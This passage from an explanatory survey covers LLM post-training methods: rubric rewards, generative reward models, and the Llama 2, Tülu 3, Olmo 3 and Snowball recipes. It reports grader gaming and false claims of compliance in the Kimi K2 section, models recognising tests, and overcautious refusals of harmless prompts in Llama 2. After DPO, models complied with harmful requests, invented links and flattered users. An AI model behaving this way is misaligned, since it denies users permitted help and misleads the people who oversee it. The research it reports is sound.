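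Gunjal and colleagues tried a second method, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. A good grader can then decide that a dangerous dose outweighs everything else, but nobody can see exactly how it weighed the criteria. This method worked better overall, and they say fixed weights may be brittle.

A right-or-wrong check is a rubric with one criterion. Longer rubrics can give partial credit. This suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If all 16 answers to a question are flawed, a rubric can still give the least flawed one a higher score.

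### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tested the medical version on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science version on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice test. In the main baseline, the same grader scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics improved on this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. Writing a rubric for each question also worked better than applying the same four general criteria, such as correctness and concision, to every question.

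In a second experiment, they trained on about 3,500 of HealthBench's own conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
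| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by about 8 points, and so did a rubric alone. Combining them added another 4. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the grader something specific to look for. Expert answers were also much more useful as references for grading than as examples for the model to imitate.

The weights mattered surprisingly little. In a separate comparison, the score was 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the category labels. With only the essential criteria, the score fell to 34.9%, so the less important criteria still helped.

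These gains are less certain because GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and the HealthBench test. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's biases would have done well on both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was much smaller, but it is better evidence of real improvement because that test has fixed answers.

### Reward models that write before they score

A classical reward model outputs only a number, while a generative reward model writes a critique and then states its score in words, such as "7 out of 10". People can read its reasons, and developers can add criteria to its prompt without retraining it. It can reach different conclusions when it judges the same answer several times, but a classical model gives the same score every time.

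Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model at DeepSeek to write its own principles for each request. It might rank accuracy highest for a tax question and originality highest for a poem. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, people wrote a short list of general principles and trained a classical reward model on the feedback model's choices.

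In a preliminary test, better principles helped a model judge answers more accurately. Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model from Google, picked the better answer in 59.1% of difficult chat comparisons without principles and in 64.0% with its own principles. It reached 68.0% with principles that had led GPT-4o to the right choice. Selecting those principles required knowing the right choices, so the 68.0% shows only what good principles could achieve.

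Training had two stages, starting from Gemma-2-27B:

1. The model wrote principles, critiques and scores for sets of answers whose best member was already known. The researchers fine-tuned it on the attempts that had picked the right answer, leaving out sets that were too easy.
2. It then trained with GRPO, earning 1 for giving the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

The second stage makes judging a checkable task, although the "right" choice often comes from preference data and has the same flaws.

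To get a better judgment, the model judges the same answers repeatedly, with new principles each time, and adds up the scores. If three rounds give two answers 7 and 7, then 8 and 6, then 6 and 7, the first answer wins by 21 to 20. A second reward model, a classical one also built on Gemma-2-27B, can filter out the less reliable judgments. These are average scores over four tests of how well a model picks the better answer:

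| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Classical reward model trained on compatible data | 68.6 |
| Generative, 1 sampled judgment | 67.9 |
| Generative, 8 judgments | 70.6 |
| Generative, 32 judgments | 71.0 |
| Generative, best 16 of 32 judgments | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 |

With one sampled judgment, the generative model was no better than the classical one, so most of its advantage came from extra computation. It remained worse on questions with checkable answers, even with 32 filtered judgments. Liu and colleagues did not use it to train a policy, which they left for future work.

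The written reasons may not always explain the score. When the researchers put the right choice in the prompt as a hint, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

### Kimi K2 as its own judge

The Chinese company Moonshot used a generative judge to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 wrote several answers to a prompt and compared them in pairs against three sets of criteria. The first covered general qualities, such as clarity, engaging conversation and an objective tone. People wrote the second for particular kinds of request. The third contained two rules meant to stop reward hacking. Answers must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and must not explain why they are good answers, because either can impress a judge without helping the user.

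A model that judges itself could drift toward the kind of answers it already tends to write. To prevent this, Moonshot kept updating the judge on K2's answers to tasks with checkable results, expecting better judgment there to carry over to subjective tasks. In public voting on Chatbot Arena that July, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models. But the ranking reflects all of K2's training, so it can't show how much self-judging contributed. DeepSeek's results give some reason to doubt that better judgment carries over. Its classical reward model was better than its other models at judging checkable answers, but among the worst on one of the broader tests.

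Moonshot acknowledged that its criteria may make K2 sound too certain when a question is ambiguous, because they penalized phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favored a single clear answer. InstructGPT, by contrast, hedged too much.

### OpenAI's training for beneficial traits

OpenAI has used specific criteria to train a model's character as well as the quality of its answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The training improved the model on 44 of 53 tests. A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of one trait and one of 12 subject areas. For example, one scenario about planning for risks involved a firmware update that could go wrong and had to be done in stages. The researchers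 wanted situations where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough. Each conversation had its own criteria for what a good answer should do and which mistakes it should avoid.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The comparison model trained with the same amount of compute, but only on ordinary data. On new scenarios testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. Scores on the 53 outside tests rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points, with 30 statistically significant improvements and 3 significant declines.

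Two more models were trained to test how far the effects carried over. One was trained without health or science conversations and still improved on health tests. The other was trained only on health conversations and improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks.

A further experiment showed that the criteria were responsible for the improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the one trained on the traits improved significantly on seven.

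The trained model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. To see whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered, and the trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests. However, the average gain was 0.20 on the seven tests that measured the trained traits and 0.06 on the other 13, and scores on three tests of deception and scheming barely changed. Refusals may therefore account for more of the improvement in those areas than the overall result suggests.

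The model might also have learned to recognize tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations, which are harder to recognize as tests, and the model improved on 14 of those 16. The average gain there was 3.6 points, so some benefit seems to reach ordinary use. The training also made the model harder to corrupt. Instructions to give bad medical advice lowered its average score on health tests from 0.46 to 0.34, while the comparison model's fell from 0.40 to 0.14.

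Jagadeesh and colleagues did not disclose which model they started from, how many conversations they used, what graded the answers or how the grades became a reward. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the experiment or tell whether OpenAI added up weighted scores for each criterion or asked for one overall score.

### Gaming the grader, and attempts to prevent it

A policy can satisfy a rubric's wording without doing what the rubric's author wanted. Gao and colleagues studied over-optimization with classical reward models, but the underlying problem remains with rubrics because the grade is still an imperfect measure of quality. Moonshot was concerned that K2 might claim to have followed an instruction, such as a length limit, without doing so. It checked compliance with a program where possible and a model judge elsewhere, and added a separate check for false claims.

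The published results show little about how serious gaming becomes in long training runs. Gunjal and colleagues trained for only 300 steps and didn't test the policy on HealthBench with an independent grader. Their results would therefore not reveal the kind of gap between the grade and real quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

One remedy is to test the reward before training on it. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a way to do this for agents that use tools. The method tries the reward on counterexamples, such as a poor answer that scores well, and after each repair it reruns the earlier cases to check that nothing else has broken. It then keeps the reward fixed during training, which provides a stable target, but the policy may still learn to exploit a fault that no counterexample exposed.

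Another approach is to revise the criteria as the model changes. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a language model reads reports of an agent's failed and successful attempts, along with a list of failures that no existing criterion caught. It proposes criteria that the successful attempts meet and the failed ones don't. It also narrows criteria too broad to distinguish good attempts from bad. This can fill gaps that nobody foresaw when writing the rubric, but it requires a way to tell which attempts failed without relying on the rubric.

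Rubrics also work alongside checkable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which combining program checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. Other researchers have used rubrics in math to penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, which a program that checks only the answer would reward.

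Detailed criteria only partly reduce a grader's biases. Model judges are still sensitive to the order and presentation of answers, so Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers before each judgment. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, rubrics helped weak graders most. Rubrics raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% when the grader was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but raised it by only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter grader.

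Good rubrics are expensive when experts write them. HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria from clinicians, or almost ten per conversation. Gunjal and colleagues' comparison suggests a cheaper method, in which experts write or approve one good answer and a model turns it into a rubric. Lambert describes another, in which a model starts from one general rubric per subject and adapts the grading to each prompt. The adaptation probably matters, given how poorly the four fixed criteria performed. Grading each criterion separately also takes more work. Checking 7.5 criteria for each of 16 answers takes 120 judgments per question, compared with 16 when the grader gives each answer a single score.

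## Published recipes from Llama 2 to Olmo 3

OpenAI withheld so much about its training for beneficial traits that outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Other developers have released far more. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2-Chat and a long account of how it had used more than a million human comparisons, but it did not release the comparisons. Ai2 released the post-training data and code for Tülu 3 in November 2024, and a year later it released everything for Olmo 3, including the pretraining data. But both Ai2 projects used almost no human judgments and got their preference data from other companies' language models instead.

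| | Llama 2-Chat | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Base and final chat models | Every stage of post-training | Every stage of training |
| Public pretraining data | No | No (starts from Meta's Llama 3.1) | Yes |
| Public post-training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| What determined the better answer | Hired annotators' choices | Mostly GPT-4o's ratings | Which of two Qwen models wrote it |

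### A million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat

Meta began with supervised fine-tuning. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they got better results by setting aside millions of examples from other datasets and using fewer examples that annotators wrote for them, stopping at 27,540. When they compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's, the model's were often just as good, so they moved their annotation effort to preference comparisons.

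Each annotator wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model and picked one. The annotator also rated the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, more than eight times as many as Anthropic's public datasets contained. Like Anthropic, Meta kept switching to its latest models. As the models improved, the share of pairs with almost no difference in quality rose sharply, which made the annotators' job harder.

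Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, and in the safety task they also marked which answers in each pair were safe. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In the remaining safety pairs, both answers were safe in 47%, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18%.

### Two reward models and a margin

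Anthropic had trained one reward model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Meta trained two, because a single model would have to recognize hostile prompts as well as pick the better answer. This is how often each model agreed with the annotators:

| Judge | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety reward model | 56.2% | 64.5% |
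| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% |

The figures look low because so many pairs had answers of similar quality. When annotators rated one answer significantly better, the helpfulness model matched their choice 80.7% of the time and the safety model 94.3%, each on its own kind of data. When they rated it only negligibly better, both models matched their choice about 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

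The usual reward model loss treats a strong preference and a weak one alike. Touvron and colleagues used the ratings to add a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log sigmoid(r chosen − r rejected − m)

If the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. With that margin, the gap has to reach 2 before the loss falls back to 0.31. The reward model therefore learns to score clearly different answers further apart. The margin improved accuracy on those pairs, and a larger margin improved it further but made the model worse at judging close pairs.

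Reinforcement learning needs a single score, so Meta combined the two models with a rule:

reward = safety score, if the prompt has a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15; otherwise, helpfulness score

If an answer to an ordinary cooking question had a safety score of 0.6 and a helpfulness score of 0.9, its reward would be 0.9. If its safety score were 0.1 instead, its reward would be 0.1. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold missed 45% of the unsafe answers. The researchers then rescaled the rewards to balance them against the KL penalty.

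### Five rounds of training

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with RLHF. For the first four, it used only rejection sampling, with answers from the latest 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller models also trained on the best of these answers. For the fifth, Meta ran PPO after rejection sampling. PPO takes only one answer per prompt, but it updates the policy after every batch, so later answers come from the updated policy. For the largest model, PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or roughly 18 to 37 hours.

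The third version trained only on answers from the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds. OpenAI had dealt with forgetting in InstructGPT in a similar way, by mixing in some of the original pretraining text.

Llama 2-Chat's results against ChatGPT depended on the judge. Meta's own reward models scored it higher on both helpfulness and safety from the third round on. The researchers suspected that these scores were biased toward their model, so they also used GPT-4 as a judge. Llama 2-Chat's lead was then smaller, though the final version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters rated the two about equally. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. Those prompts included no coding or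 reasoning, where the base model was weaker. On one programming test, the base model solved 29.9% of the problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

### When safety training goes too far

Meta tested how much safety data to use by training six models on about 900,000 helpfulness comparisons and different shares of about 100,000 safety comparisons, from none to all. More safety data greatly improved the answers to dangerous prompts, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same.

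But the models trained on more safety data also refused more harmless requests. The model trained on all of the safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it refused a much higher share of 210 harmless prompts that the researchers had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a candy. A word like "bomb" could be enough to cause a wrongful refusal. An average over ordinary prompts can't reveal this fault because so few of them contain such words.

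Several parts of the training probably encouraged refusals. When a prompt had a risk tag, only the safety score counted, so the helpfulness model could not penalize an unnecessary refusal. Some human-written examples also taught the model to refuse. In one, the annotator wrote both a request for a brutal roast with swearing and a refusal saying that deliberately hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable.

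Meta also used context distillation, which means generating answers with an extra instruction and then training the model to give them without it. Here the instruction was to be safe and responsible. Using it on ordinary prompts led to more false refusals, so Meta limited it to hostile prompts and kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

Touvron and colleagues admitted that sometimes "our safety tuning goes too far". They warned that the model might decline reasonable requests or add too many safety details. Anthropic had found a similar fault in its own models a year earlier.

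Outsiders could download Llama 2-Chat and test it, as Sharma and colleagues did for sycophancy. They could also follow Meta's method with their own data. But without Meta's comparisons, they couldn't remove some of the safety data and retrain the reward models to find out which examples had caused the refusals. Llama 2-Chat relied little on other companies' models. People compared answers from Meta's own models, although the reward models were also trained on public datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

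### Llama 3 switches to DPO

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta replaced PPO with DPO. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO took less compute for large models and performed better. Models also generated much more of the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples from Llama 3 and a version of it specialized for code. Training the largest model on its own solutions didn't help at first and could make it worse. Meta then ran the solutions through automatic checks and tests, and had the model revise those that failed. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision.

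### Tülu 3 and its three stages

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues noted in *Tülu 3* (2024) that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data as of November 20, 2024. They wanted to show that an open recipe could compete, and they started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which allows a direct comparison with Meta's own post-training.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 939,344 prompts. The researchers usually kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it. GPT-4o wrote new answers where none existed or the old ones came from weaker models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to the new Python problems. To vary the new prompts, the researchers asked for problems suited to particular characters, such as a machine learning researcher, taken from about 250,000 short descriptions. They also removed prompts that overlapped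 with their tests, including 11.3% of one math dataset.

Most of the data improved the skill it was meant for. Without the math data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Removing the safety data lowered the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other skills about the same.

The second stage was DPO, with 271,409 preference pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B. For each prompt, GPT-4o rated four models' answers from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback. The answer with the highest average became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer was drawn at random from those with lower averages. Some pairs included an answer from the fine-tuned Tülu model itself, and this on-policy data improved the results.

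Lambert and colleagues made other pairs without a judge. They had GPT-4o relax one requirement in a prompt, then used an answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected answer to the original. For example, if the original prompt asks for exactly three paragraphs, the relaxed version might drop that limit, and a five-paragraph answer to it would become the rejected answer.

In Tülu 3's experiments, using more prompts helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts didn't, even when this expanded a dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000. The choice of judge hardly mattered. Models trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3, and those trained on labels from the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B averaged 57.2, so Tülu 3 could have used an open-weight judge with almost no loss in quality.

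The choice of algorithm mattered less than the settings used. An early model averaged 55.7 before preference tuning, 55.2 after ordinary DPO and 55.5 after the best PPO run. With a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its length, the average was 57.3 with the best settings and 46.8 with the worst. In a later comparison, PPO scored nearly as well as DPO but took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one.

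The third stage was RLVR, with 29,946 prompts. Half were math problems, and the rest had requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit. The policy was trained with PPO and received 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Adding a reward model's score to this reward made the results noisier and generally worse. Lambert's rounder figures of a million preference pairs and 10,000 checkable prompts don't match the paper's counts.

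The table gives scores after each stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and HumanEval tests programming:

| Test | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, RLVR | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO | 70B, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
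| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

DPO raised the 8B model's average by 4.1 points, of which AlpacaEval accounts for 1.8. That part of the gain is the least certain, because one OpenAI model labeled the training data and another judged the test. The math gains don't have this problem. DPO also made both models it trained less safe and slightly worse at programming.

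RLVR added much less. Its gains were mostly on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, and its training prompts either came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets or used IFEval's types of instruction. The researchers also picked the final 8B version by its scores on MATH and IFEval. The largest model, with 405B parameters, benefited more. DPO had lowered its MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3.

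Across 12 tests, Tülu 3 scored higher on average than Meta's assistants built from the same base models, by 65.1 to 62.9 at 8B and 76.2 to 74.1 at 70B. At 8B, Tülu 3 led by about 10 points on both AlpacaEval and safety, but by only half a point on average across the other ten tests, and Meta's model was better at programming. Ai2 had used the same 12 tests to develop the recipe, though it held back a second set of tests to check for overfitting.

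Ai2 released the models from every stage, a reward model, the datasets and the code. The release couldn't include the pretraining data, which belonged to Meta. Later in November 2024, Ai2 applied much the same recipe to its own OLMo 2, whose pretraining data is public. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also describes a focus on permissively licensed post-training data.

### Learning from the gap between two answers

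Because Ai2 had released the 8B model from before DPO, other researchers could change the preference data and keep everything else the same. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes such an experiment. Ai2 had taken care to find good chosen answers, many from strong models. In the new pairs, the chosen answers came from small models, such as Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, and the rejected answers were worse still. After DPO on these pairs, the model scored 0.4 points higher on average than Ai2's own version.

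The hypothesis is that the gap, or delta, between the two answers matters more than the quality of the better one. The most striking evidence is that the model in training gained 5.5 points on GSM8K when the chosen answers came from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which was worse at GSM8K than the model itself. Imitating a weaker model's answers is unlikely to explain that gain.

The DPO update suggests why this can work. It pushes the two answers in opposite directions, so whatever they have in common largely cancels out. Suppose both answers to a word problem contain the same arithmetic mistake, but only the chosen one keeps track of the units. The update then pushes the model toward tracking units and does little to reinforce the mistake.

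Pairs of this kind also need no judge. If one model is reliably better than the other, developers can label all its answers as chosen, though some labels will be wrong because the weaker model sometimes does better. Any other consistent difference between the two models will also affect training. If the stronger one writes longer answers, for example, the policy may learn to write longer answers too.

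### How Ai2 used the gap in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before it answers. For its preference pairs, Ai2 took the chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, which is about 50 times smaller. The size gap is much wider than in the earlier experiment, and the chosen answers came from one of the best open-weight reasoning models of its size, so the pairs don't test whether weak answers are enough. They do get around the shortage of open models that were clearly better than the one Ai2 was training.

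In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples with long reasoning, DPO on the Qwen pairs, and reinforcement learning. Each stage improved the model. They credit DPO with extending the model's reasoning beyond what fine-tuning alone could achieve, and with preparing it for reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 experiments had given some evidence of the second benefit. RLVR reached the same training reward whether it started from the model before or after DPO, but starting from a stronger model usually gave better test scores.

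The reinforcement learning stage covered code and general chat as well as math and exact instructions. Ai2 later let it run for longer, which produced an improved model called Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The table compares this model with Ai2's previous one and with the source of its chosen answers:

| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest math) | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
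| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 36.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 38.0 | 69.1 | 75.6 |

Olmo did better than Qwen at contest math and following instructions, and worse at programming, science and chat. Ai2 trained it on about a sixth as many tokens. The base model also changed between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from post-training.

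Ai2 also made Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. For this version, the researchers added longer conversations to the delta learning data and adjusted the lengths of the answers to encourage brevity.

The original 32B Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, partly because the researchers repeated each stage with different settings.

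The public data lets outsiders study how much reinforcement learning depends on what the base model has already seen, a question that DeepSeek's R1-Zero had left open. If the pretraining data contains the test questions, even random rewards can seem to work as well as correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues released models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, along with training problems that they had checked for overlap with the pretraining data.

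Other researchers have also used the intermediate models to find out when a change happens, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six base models with their finished versions to study how post-training changes the way models use their internal representations. The study could follow the change stage by stage only in OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus, because their developers had released the intermediate models.

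Researchers can trace a behavior of Olmo 3 to a training example, but if Qwen wrote that example, they can't trace it further because Qwen's training data is not public. The Qwen pairs also contain no human choices, so they can't show what people would have preferred.

### Snowball and the lag behind open-weight models

The newest fully open work comes from Marin, a nonprofit-funded project that began at Stanford in 2024. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, call it an "open lab" because it publishes its experiments and training logs as well as its data and code. On most days, one person kept the training of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model running, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

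On October 29, 2026, Open Athena, an organization that helps develop Marin's models, announced Snowball v0.1, which has 67 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion for each token. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Marin's public evaluation policy specifies which tests to use and how to rank the models, so anyone can check the claim.

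By these tests, Snowball is about as good as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Snowball's average rank across all the tests was 8.13 and gpt-oss's was 8.93 (lower is better), but a difference of less than 4.14 isn't statistically significant. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, almost 15 months before Snowball, which fits the upper end of Feuer's estimate. When the Marin team adjusted the scores for the computation used in training, Snowball had the best average rank, but its lead over the next model wasn't significant. Feuer calls the science behind this adjustment immature.

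Snowball's post-training was much messier than a sequence of three stages. The team made over 100 post-trained versions, 14 of which form the released model's family tree. They used supervised fine-tuning, RLVR, model merging and final-token preference optimization, which, as its name suggests, focuses on a single token rather than a whole answer. Each generation improved overall, but most versions got worse on at least some tests. Marin's public map of the versions includes dead ends that a paper describing only the final recipe would omit, and it links each version to its data, code and experiments. Outsiders can use it to look up where the training answers came from, including any written by other companies' models.

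Feuer attributes much of the difficulty to a lack of public material for reinforcement learning. Open-source software is less mature than the leading companies' tools, and very little high-quality data is available. Some newer companies buy private datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams, whereas Marin adapted open-source tools. Researchers from outside Open Athena and Stanford made substantial contributions for the first time. For example, Harshit Varma at UC Berkeley used a new fine-tuning method to make Snowball better at working in a computer terminal, and Marianna Nezhurina at the Jülich Supercomputing Center taught it to correct its own mistakes.

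## The case for open preference data and training methods

The developers of Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Snowball published their post-training data and code, while most companies keep theirs private. The argument that more developers should publish has three premises:

1. Outsiders can find out why a model behaves as it does only if they can see its training data and repeat its training.
2. Whoever judges the answers shapes the model, so the public should be able to see whose judgments a developer used.
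3. Researchers and smaller companies need data and methods to study models and build their own.

Open weights meet these needs only in part. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) uses "open source" only for models whose developers also release the training data and code. By that standard, the best-known downloadable models, including those from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, have only open weights. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between, because NVIDIA releases much but not all of their data. Anyone can run or adapt an open-weight model, but its weights don't show which comparisons it learned from.

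### Tracing a fault to its training examples

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Its *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, investigates a fault in Ai2's OLMo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. After DPO, it complied much more often. Without the formatting instruction, both versions refused.

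To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri summarized each answer numerically by averaging the model's internal activity over it. They took prompts on which the two versions behaved differently, subtracted the earlier version's summary from the later one's, and averaged the differences to get a direction that represents the fault. Then, for each of 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's summary from the chosen answer's and looked for differences that pointed in a similar direction. In the closest matches, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

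They tested these suspicions by changing the data and running DPO again:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 most suspect pairs | 63% |
| Swap "chosen" and "rejected" in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the worst 4 of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Because this result comes from retraining the model, it is good evidence that the pairs caused the fault. Removing the suspect pairs did not hurt the model's math or its ability to follow instructions, while swapping their labels lowered its math score slightly. The search cost about $30 in computing, but it required the model from before DPO, every preference pair, and a record of which model wrote each answer. Someone with only the final weights could have noticed the fault but not run any of these tests.

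### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A later Goodfire study tried to predict such changes before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used Dolci, the data that Ai2 released for Olmo 3's post-training, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. Most of their experiments trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on this data:

1. They fine-tuned the base model on Ai2's example answers.
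2. They ran the model on both answers in each pair and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one concept.
3. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones.
4. They predicted that DPO would strengthen those concepts, then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after.

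The predictions for the dataset as a whole closely matched what happened (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), perhaps because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that DPO made four Llama and Olmo models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ai2 had measured a similar loss of safety in Tülu 3. Goodfire's paper describes one preference pair in which the user sets a request for drugs in a lawless fictional world, and the chosen answer complies while the rejected one refuses.

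Other effects were harder to anticipate. After DPO, the model gave more web links when people asked about sensitive topics, and it invented nearly all of the links. It praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics. It also wrote enthusiastic fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Developers are unlikely to have a test for the fan fiction, but it showed up as a cluster in the data.

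Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the loss of safety. The most consistent one changed the reward:

corrected reward = reward − λ × concept score

The concept score measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted behavior, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the correction. In DPO, the correction adds λ times the difference between the two answers' concept scores to the margin inside the loss. Suppose training is just starting, so the margin is 0, and the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one for complying with harmful requests. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of the judge's choice rises from 50% to 88%, so the pair's weight in the update falls from 0.5 to 0.12. The policy then learns little from the pair because the concept already explains most of the label.

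With a large enough λ, the models refused more harmful requests than they had before DPO, while keeping much of DPO's improvement on other tests. Filtering the data can only stop a model from learning a behavior, whereas this method can make the behavior less common than it was before training.

The narrower faults were harder to fix. The researchers only partly reduced the invented links, and their reductions in physics flattery and strange fan fiction were not statistically significant. Some of the fan fiction behavior remained even after they removed fan fiction from the preference data. When they looked for the reason, they found a much larger cluster of fan fiction in the supervised fine-tuning examples, which Ai2 had also published.

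In September 2026 Ai2 published an account of this work, in which Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, says that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Both organizations have reasons to present the work favorably, since Goodfire sells a tool based on these methods and Ai2 promotes open models. But anyone can download the same data, which makes the work easy to check.

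Others have used Olmo for similar purposes. *Where do LLM values come from* tracks how Olmo's values change during post-training. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), two researchers estimated which kinds of training documents taught the model to reason about people's beliefs and emotions.

### When no example is to blame

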